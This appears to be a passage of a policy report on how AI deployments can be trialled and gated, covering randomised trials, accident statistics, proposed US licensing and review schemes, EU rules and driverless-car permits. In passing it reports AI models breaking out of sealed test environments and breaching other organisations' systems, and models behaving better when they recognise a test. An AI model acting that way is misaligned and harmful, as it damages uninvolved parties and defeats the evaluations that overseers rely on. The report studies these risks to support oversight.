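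Three of the seven rows include a stop: Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, the government suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Three in seven is not a reliable estimate of how often releases fail a test. Journalists write more about cancelled or suspended models than about uneventful launches, which would make stops look too common, but a company can also drop a model it never announced, and outsiders won't count it.

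### Exposure before release

*Internal deployment* means the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It may last for weeks or months before the first customer gets access. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon for programming and research when Google announced it, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). They used it to convert software libraries from one programming language to another and to look for ways to save memory in data centres. Google later said the model had helped increase the code submitted by AI agents by more than 35 per cent and reduce the number of changes engineers had to reverse by nearly a third.

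Developers can learn a lot from using a model internally, because their staff know the technology, can report faults directly and can compare the model with the previous one on the same work. But staff are not typical users, and few of them will try to misuse the model. They may also give it access to valuable systems that the company would never open to customers, so a mistake during internal use can do more damage than one made by a member of the public using a chat interface.

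Testing has caused harm outside the companies as well. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had entered other organisations' systems without permission. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the incidents involving Anthropic's models dated back to April.

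The organisations affected were not taking part in a staged release and had not agreed to bear any risk. In a policy trial, evaluators would call this a spillover. A staged release limits who may use a model, but a model that can act on the internet may affect people who have never had access to it. A check made just before the first customer gets access comes too late to prevent this kind of harm.

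Both companies responded by changing the steps before release. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Anthropic developed new measures of how likely a model is to break out of a test environment, and said that the 5.2 models were less likely to do so than earlier versions. California requires large developers to publish safety policies that cover internal use as well as public launch.

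At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company wanted to protect its models' weights better before training began, since a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one. It also wanted to raise its standards for *alignment*, which means making a model act as its developers intend. It moved dozens of employees from building new models to security, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

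## What could a trial of an AI deployment detect, and what would it miss?

A developer that gives selected customers early access to a model can see how they use it, but not how they would have managed without it. Assigning access by lottery would provide a comparison group. Researchers have already run randomised trials of AI's effects on programming, laboratory work and persuasion, and a trial can measure effects that are common and appear quickly. Rare accidents are much harder to detect, and a trial may miss deliberate misuse altogether.

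### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran one of these trials in the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 jobs. When they could, they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

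The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the jobs took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. A company that relied on their feedback would have wrongly concluded that AI saved time. However, these programmers were unusual because they knew their projects very well and had to meet strict standards, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

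METR began a second trial that August, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. This time many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial probably missed the people who expected most from AI, so it probably understates the benefit. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also kept some jobs out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers more reluctant.

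METR (2026) estimates from raw figures, which may be unreliable, that AI cut working time by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4 per cent for the 47 new ones. Both margins of error include a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. METR wrote the 18 per cent figure as "a speedup of -18%". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the original group's result hardly changed, so it seems to have read the minus sign as a slowdown.

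A comparison with no AI at all may therefore be practical only while a tool is new. It also gets more expensive as AI improves, because people need more and more extra time to do the same job without it, as METR (2026) notes in its report on a survey of 349 technical workers. The survey also shows why the choice of outcome matters. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR suspects that people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before.

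METR has since run a pilot in which every participant used AI and was randomly assigned a model (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. METR tested only one task, and the figure could be very different for another. But comparing new and old models is useful for deciding on a release, because most people who get a new model already have an old one.

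### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Researchers can't safely test that directly, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used safer tasks that require similar skills. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

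The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four of the people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of those without it (6.6 per cent).

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work proved far harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced people's chances a little or more than doubled them. The result is still useful because it suggests that a fivefold increase is unlikely.

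When few people finish a task, partial progress is a more sensitive measure than completion. Participants with AI did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, though the gap was not quite statistically significant. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

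### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test on a large scale, because people can take part online and a typical conversation lasts less than 15 minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or model arguing for it, and rated it again. The researchers used six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

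Elite debaters, four of them former world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

The trial also tested a possible remedy. When the researchers made the models match the debaters' message length and writing speed, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage seemed to depend on the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate. A developer could use the same design to check whether a limit on message length works before imposing it on everyone.

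In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect among those who replied to questions about policy had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. A trial that ended on the day of the conversation would have greatly overstated the lasting effect of one conversation. But people may talk to a model every day, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. The experiments also do not show what happens in an election where both sides use the same models.

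### Results about last year's models

By the time these trials appeared, developers had already released newer models.

| Trial | Main models | When it ran | Published | A newer model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI o3 | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
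| Hackenburg and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 | October 2025 to May 2026 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |
| METR, fixed task | Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 | 2026 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The biology trial was published six months after its last session. Delays like this may now matter more. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, six months brings almost as much progress as a year used to. Outsiders can only partly check this finding because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

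Some trial results go out of date faster than others. If models keep getting more capable, a large effect, such as the one found in the persuasion trial, probably still gives a reasonable minimum for what newer models can do, but a finding of no clear effect, as in the laboratory trial, soon stops being reassuring. Stronger safeguards could reverse this pattern for ordinary users, whose models might refuse to help. Repeating an old trial with a new model takes less work than designing one from scratch, and it would show how quickly the effect is changing.

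### How many clean uses are enough?

Suppose a model completes a million tasks without causing a serious accident. If the true chance of an accident in each task is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Statisticians usually take the highest plausible accident rate to be the value of p that would make a clean record over n tasks only 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = 3.0, so the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3 ÷ n. After a million clean tasks, the rate could still be as high as 3 per million. If the public then gives the model 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 accidents a day.

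A longer trial lowers the limit, but slowly. If the developer first releases the model to users who account for 1 per cent of those 100 million tasks, a month without an accident brings the limit down to ten accidents a day at full scale. Getting it down to one a day would take 300 days without an accident. For an accident so bad that even one a year would be too many, the model would need an accident-free record equal to three years of full public use, which no trial can provide before release.

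A trial is much better at detecting a model that is worse than expected. If the accident rate were 1 in 100,000, a million tasks would produce ten accidents on average, and almost certainly at least one.

The developer may instead want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old model has an accident in 1 of every 100,000 tasks and the new one has twice as many. Chance decides which model handles each task. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the formula used earlier for the jobseekers gives

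n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.00001, p₂ is 0.00002 and their average, p̄, is 0.000015. The first term is 7.85, the second is almost exactly 0.00003, and the squared difference is 0.0000000001. So

n = 7.85 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.0000000001 ≈ 2.4 million tasks per group

A trial of that size would have, on average, about 24 accidents with the old model and 47 with the new one. It needs about that many accidents no matter how rare they are, so if the old model causes an accident in 1 in a million tasks, each group needs about 24 million tasks.

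A large developer could collect 4.7 million tasks within hours of a full release, or in five days from 1 per cent of users. Recognising the accidents is harder. Checking each task for one minute would take more than 40 years of full-time work. An automatic classifier that raised a false alarm once in 1,000 tasks would produce about 4,700 false alarms alongside the 71 real accidents. Staff could check these alarms by hand, but would never see the accidents the classifier missed. If it caught only half of them, the upper limit on accidents after a million apparently clean tasks would double, to 600 a day.

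Tasks are not fully independent either. A hundred requests from one company may all use the same software and run into the same fault. With 100 tasks per customer and an intra-cluster correlation of only 0.01, comparing the two models would require about twice as many tasks as it would if the tasks were independent.

When accidents are too rare to count, the developer can count something more common that tends to come before them, much as Hong and colleagues tracked partial progress. For example, it might record how often a model tries to use a password without permission. A trial could quickly detect a doubling in these attempts, but the developer would still have to assume that more attempts lead to more accidents.

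### People who never joined the trial

A trial that records only what happens to users will miss harm to other people. Programming provides a mild example. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed about 300 million work records from hundreds of software firms, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz (*AI píše o třetinu víc kódu. Jenže hotového softwaru nepřibývá*). After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers produced about 30 per cent more code, but the number of finished tasks did not change significantly. Colleagues took 49 per cent longer to review each proposed change.

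The firms chose when to adopt the agents, so other changes may explain part of this. But *Vibe Coding* cites telemetry from 22,000 programmers that shows a similar pattern, in which review times and faults grew several times faster than individual programmers' gains.

METR's first trial counted the programmer's own time but not the reviewer's. A trial that gave AI to half the programmers in each team could overstate AI's usefulness if the other half finished less of their own work because they were reviewing their colleagues' extra code.

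Randomising whole teams or firms would deal with this spillover, but not with harm done over the internet. The victim of an AI-assisted fraud or break-in could be anywhere, including in the control group. An evaluator would need reports from victims and some way to trace each incident to a model, and many victims will never know a model was involved.

### Attackers who wait

An early group of customers also provides little evidence about misuse. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a new model for a serious crime. A trial with 10,000 users chosen at random has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such person. If 100 million people later get access, about 1,000 of them will be such people. Criminals also have good reason to wait until anyone can sign up, and the developer usually vets its first customers, which makes the trial safer but less informative.

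Misuse also does not happen at a steady rate. Once someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it the same day, so a first month with no misuse is weak evidence that there will be none in the second.

Developers therefore pay experts to attack their models before release. These tests can show that an attack is possible, but not how many people will attempt it, and they depend on the testers thinking of the right attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the existing methods for anticipating misuse immature and reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A trial like the one in the biology laboratory provides some of the missing evidence by measuring how much a model would help someone who tried. But the laboratory trial used novices, and a trained biologist with the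 same model might get much further.

### Updates during the trial

Hong and colleagues gave participants access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the biology trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Their result therefore applies to a changing set of models, which included neither of these two for most of the trial.

Keeping the models fixed would have produced a result about one set of models that people were about to stop using. A trial in which the models change is useful to a company deciding whether to buy a subscription, because the service it buys will keep changing too. A government deciding whether to allow a particular model needs evidence about that model, so a trial that keeps it fixed would be more useful.

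After an update, a developer may have to start counting rare accidents again from zero. Suppose it releases a new version every six weeks and tries each one on 1 per cent of its users throughout that time. Even if it sees no accidents, it cannot rule out a rate of about seven a day at full scale. It can rule out lower rates only if it has good reason to think that the old version's safety record applies to the new one. That may be true after a small correction, but a newly trained model could fail in quite different ways.

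### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug's chemistry, a model's behaviour may change because it is in a trial. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models, and OpenAI reported that some models misbehaved less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Soon afterwards Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved somewhat worse when its researchers suppressed the model's internal signals linked to recognising a test.

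This undermines the arithmetic above, which holds only if a model behaves in the trial as it will in public use. If the model is more careful whenever a task looks artificial, the developer could run a billion artificial tasks and still have no reliable upper bound on the accident rate. A trial with real customers is less vulnerable to this problem because their requests are real. Developers can also build tests from old customer requests, with private details removed. Neither method helps much with the most dangerous situations, because customers seldom create them and developers have to invent them.

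### Trial phases in medicine

Medical researchers have gone further than most in adapting trials to AI. In 2025, Jacqueline You and colleagues proposed in the journal npj Digital Medicine that hospitals introduce AI tools in four phases modelled on drug trials. The table lists the phases, with a possible equivalent for a general-purpose model.

| Phase | In a hospital | For a general-purpose model |
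|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Test the tool on past records, where it cannot affect patients | Test the model on old requests and in sealed environments |
| 2. Efficacy | See whether it works under controlled conditions, for example in the background while staff work as usual | Run it beside the current model without sending its answers to customers |
| 3. Effectiveness | Compare it with usual care in wider use | Give it to a random share of customers and compare them with the rest |
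| 4. Monitoring | Watch for errors and declining performance after rollout | Keep counting accidents, including those reported by non-users |

Developers could add a background run of the new model to their current release process at little expense. They would see how its answers to real requests differ from the old model's before anyone relied on the new answers. Background runs work less well for agents. When a model books travel or changes a database, the consequences appear only after it acts, so a developer running it in the background can only simulate them.

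Phase 3 would provide the comparison group that a release to hand-picked customers lacks. Hospitals have run such comparisons on a large scale. In Sweden, for example, researchers randomised more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support, and screening detected about 29 per cent more cancers in the AI-supported group. But that tool was built for one task, and doctors agreed on what counted as success. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so its developer would have to choose a few outcomes to measure and might choose the wrong ones.

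Drug trials also struggle to detect rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Regulators accept this partly because they can keep monitoring the drug after approval and withdraw it. Under a phased system, an AI model would therefore still need monitoring after release, and someone would still need the power to withdraw it.

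### Trials that never end

Other medical researchers think fixed phases work poorly for AI. Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu argued in the same journal in 2025 that trials should cover the whole system, including the staff who use it, and continue while the system changes. A hospital would monitor results continuously and use them to adjust the tool, much as some drug trials change doses or drop treatments under rules agreed in advance.

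This comes closer to how AI companies already work, and it would let a trial continue through an update. Each time the developer released a new version, it could keep a random share of users on the old one for a few weeks and compare the two groups. But without a final report, it is less clear when anyone has to make a decision. Checking the results repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely unless the trial's rules account for the repeated checks, as with the interim findings of policy pilots.

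Small changes can also add up unnoticed. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of tasks, and each update raises the rate by a twentieth. The developer would need about 640,000 tasks per group to detect one such change, so a smaller trial would probably pass every update. After ten updates, the rate would be about 1.6 per cent, and the developer could detect the difference from the original version with only about 5,000 tasks per group. But it would have to keep some users on the original throughout, without the later improvements and with any unrepaired security flaws.

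## What would proposed gates on AI deployment require?

Unlike a continuous trial, a stage gate obliges someone to act on the evidence. During 2026, American companies, campaigners and members of Congress published competing designs for an AI stage gate. The designs differ on which models have to pass, who supplies the evidence, who decides, what happens if the decision is late, and how approval can be withdrawn. Most are vaguer about who decides than the Medicare gate described earlier, which requires an actuary to certify the savings.

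### Licensing modelled on drug approval

The strictest design would keep a model off the market until a regulator approved it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments that meet a minimum standard.

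Carpenter and Ezell thought that a simple copy of drug approval would suit AI badly. A drug company tests a fixed molecule for a named disease, but an AI developer keeps updating its model and other firms build products on it, so it is unclear what a licence would cover. Nobody can list all the possible harms or estimate how likely they are, and some would affect people who never used the model. They expected better tests, and experience with lighter rules, to solve some of these problems.

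In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) was more optimistic and sketched how a licence might develop. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval to train models as well as to release them. If tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to the advanced chips they need.

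In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, suggested reviewing AI models the way the FDA reviews drugs. Other officials had to walk this back, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same part of the order sets up a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a mandatory system would also need.

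Anthropic prefers the comparison with aircraft. In June it proposed mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and fines would be tied to global revenue (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). This test is narrower than the FDA's, because nobody would have to show that a model was useful, whereas a drug company has to show that its product works.

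### A review that cannot stop a release

OpenAI published a milder proposal the same month. In its blueprint, the company asks Congress to require that the most capable models be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

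Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, annotated this blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. She concludes that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. Publicity and the prospect of being sued may be enough to make a developer careful about most harms, but they protect much less against a catastrophe, because a court award cannot undo one. Khan does see a legitimate reason for the design, since it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

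She is more critical of the deadline, because it makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. Releases do come in clusters. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three sets of models on 5, 9 and 17 November 2026. Suppose they had submitted them for review at the same intervals, to an agency with two teams that each needed 30 days per review. The third review could not have started until the first team finished, and would have ended 48 days after the model was submitted. With a 30-day limit, OpenAI could have released that model only 12 days into its review.

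Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, which would have been enough in this example. More money would also help, but she thinks the main shortage is of experts, whom AI companies can pay far more. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI.

The agency would also need reliable ways to measure risk. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI that improves itself, and that the blueprint would have CAISI develop them with the companies it evaluates. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI was ready, the country would for a time have neither those state laws nor a working federal system for evaluating the risks.

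The American AI Security Act, introduced by two House members on 10 November, would give the reviewer more power. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and again after any substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological abilities, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But this bill, too, would let the developer proceed if the government does not finish in time.

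### Permanent examiners and emergency orders

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would rely less on a single check before launch. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes rules for any developer that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and has used, or begun to use, at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train one model. The regulator would have to revise the computing threshold regularly, because computing power is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. The rules would cover internal deployment as well as public release.

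Each developer would publish a safety policy that met federal minimum standards and included the conditions under which the developer would stop. Government teams would test the models, and permanent examiners would inspect the developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. If the government and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they settled the dispute. Delay would therefore favour caution, which is the opposite of its effect under OpenAI's rule.

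Named senior officials could halt a model's development or use, or recall it, in response to dangers that the standards had not foreseen. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under these rules, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep Fable 5 suspended. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do what the reported jailbreak had unlocked, the government might well have lost.

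Since nobody can recall published weights, the only effective gate for models released that way comes before release.

### Thresholds and evaluators inside companies

Developers already have their own gates. A company's safety policy typically names levels of dangerous ability, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating, and lists the safeguards a model needs at each level. The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether to proceed. It can also rewrite the policy whenever it likes, as ARI complains.

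Some researchers want developers to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Belfield notes that operators of nuclear power plants already have to do this. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step in the argument instead of asking whether the model failed any of a fixed set of tests. For example, if a developer argues that its model is safe because classifiers block dangerous requests, the reviewer could ask how many they miss. The reviewer must be able to reject a safety case for it to be of much use as a gate.

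In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on much the same terms as employees, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see failed tests and internal warnings that never reach a published report, but the company would still make the decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It calls for each company to name a person who can, and to show that the power has been used or tested.

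Amodei went further in a 30 November essay pitched as "Part Two" of September's, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) reports that he called for laws that would make testing mandatory, put evaluators inside companies and block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that companies would assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally.

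Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait gives staff time to find problems, but it isn't a test on its own, because it ends after two weeks whether or not anyone has looked for them.

The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Which models | Who supplies evidence | Who decides | If the decision is late | After release |
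|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence like the FDA's | All in a defined class | Developer, through required trials | Regulator | The model waits | Regulator can withdraw the licence |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable; threshold not yet set | CAISI | Developer | Developer may release | New evaluation of later versions that cross a threshold |
| American AI Security Act | Models covered by future regulations | Developer and NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | Developer may release | New review after a substantial change |
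| ARI's blueprint | Large developers, by computing power and spending | Government examiners | Regulator, with courts reviewing emergency orders | Work stops while a safeguard is in dispute | Emergency recall |
| Company policy | Models above the company's own thresholds | Mostly the company | The company | The company chooses | The company can switch the model off |

### Has the US government been holding models back?

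ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the United States already has a gate on deployment, though Congress never passed a law creating one.

The order of 2 June invited developers to show the government their models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later relied on the Commerce Department's powers over exports. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month, its first customers needed the government's approval. OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal arrangement. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has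 Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Later that month two unnamed sources told CNBC that the government was now deciding which organisations could have early access to new models. The reposted report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases.

There is strong evidence that the criteria are unstated. In August the administration finished its framework for reviewing models but decided to show it only to selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according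 to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A small developer that has not seen the framework cannot prepare for it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favours the large companies that have seen it.

The word "regularly" is harder to support. The well-documented cases are the suspension of Anthropic's two models and the limited release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI agreed to on request. New flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reached paying users in the autumn. But a confidential review could delay a launch without outsiders knowing, and a company that had watched the suspension of Fable 5 might not feel free to refuse a request. Critics on both the left and the right call the system de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should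 Be Done* (2026) made that criticism in June, before the framework existed.

The legal basis is also weak. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that the president could not create a permit system without a law authorizing it, and that courts would quickly block one. Courts have less chance to intervene when companies comply with informal requests.

In December 2026 the official position is still that reviews are voluntary. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies that had signed a self-policing accord with the president agreed with his officials on 3 December that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Congress has not passed a gate. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and *November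 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Lori Trahan, is rewriting a bill on frontier models that would add audits and incident reports.

### What European and state laws already provide

The European Union's AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models either, but it lets the authorities act after release. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of ARI's figure, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

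The act has separate rules for AI systems with particular high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. It requires member states to set up *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The authority can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. The sandboxes were originally due to open by 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline by a year.

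A company can also test a high-risk system on the public outside a sandbox for up to six months, with one extension of the same length. It needs an approved plan and, in most cases, participants' informed consent, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions are stricter than any that apply to the early customers of a frontier model. But if the authority does not respond within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law says otherwise. European legislators thus treat a late response the same way OpenAI does, but for a trial of limited length rather than a full release.

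Most companies will certify their own high-risk systems as meeting the act's requirements. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none of them makes a developer wait for approval before deploying a model. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's adds an audit by an outside firm. Such an audit can catch a developer breaking its own policy, but ARI notes that the state laws do not guarantee that the policy is adequate.

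### California's permits for driverless cars

California has for years required permits for another kind of AI, self-driving cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits in sequence. The first allows a company to test cars with a safety driver behind the wheel, the second to test them without one, and the third to offer them to the public. A separate regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may charge passengers.

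Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had all the permits it needed by August 2023, when the commission allowed it to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video at meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. Because the gate relied on the company for evidence,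 officials nearly missed the most important fact about the accident.

Withdrawal worked well in other respects. The DMV acted within about three weeks and let Cruise keep its permit to test with safety drivers, so the company could go back a stage instead of closing. San Francisco had other taxis, and few people depended on Cruise. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the company's taxi business in December 2024.

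The three steps remain, and Waymo, Cruise's former rival, runs a large paid service under them. Rules the DMV completed in 2026 require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars before a company can apply for the next. They also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, or where and in what weather it drives, without suspending the whole permit. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

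The mileage rule can identify cars that drive badly, but it provides almost no evidence about how often they will kill people. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. By the statistical rule used earlier, 50,000 miles without a death shows only that the rate is probably below 3 per 50,000 miles, which is 5,000 times the human rate. It would take about 250 million miles without a death to rule out a rate worse than the human one. California therefore lets companies expand before anyone knows how often their cars will kill people, and relies on reports from the road and its power to suspend the companies.

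### Drugs sold before the final trial

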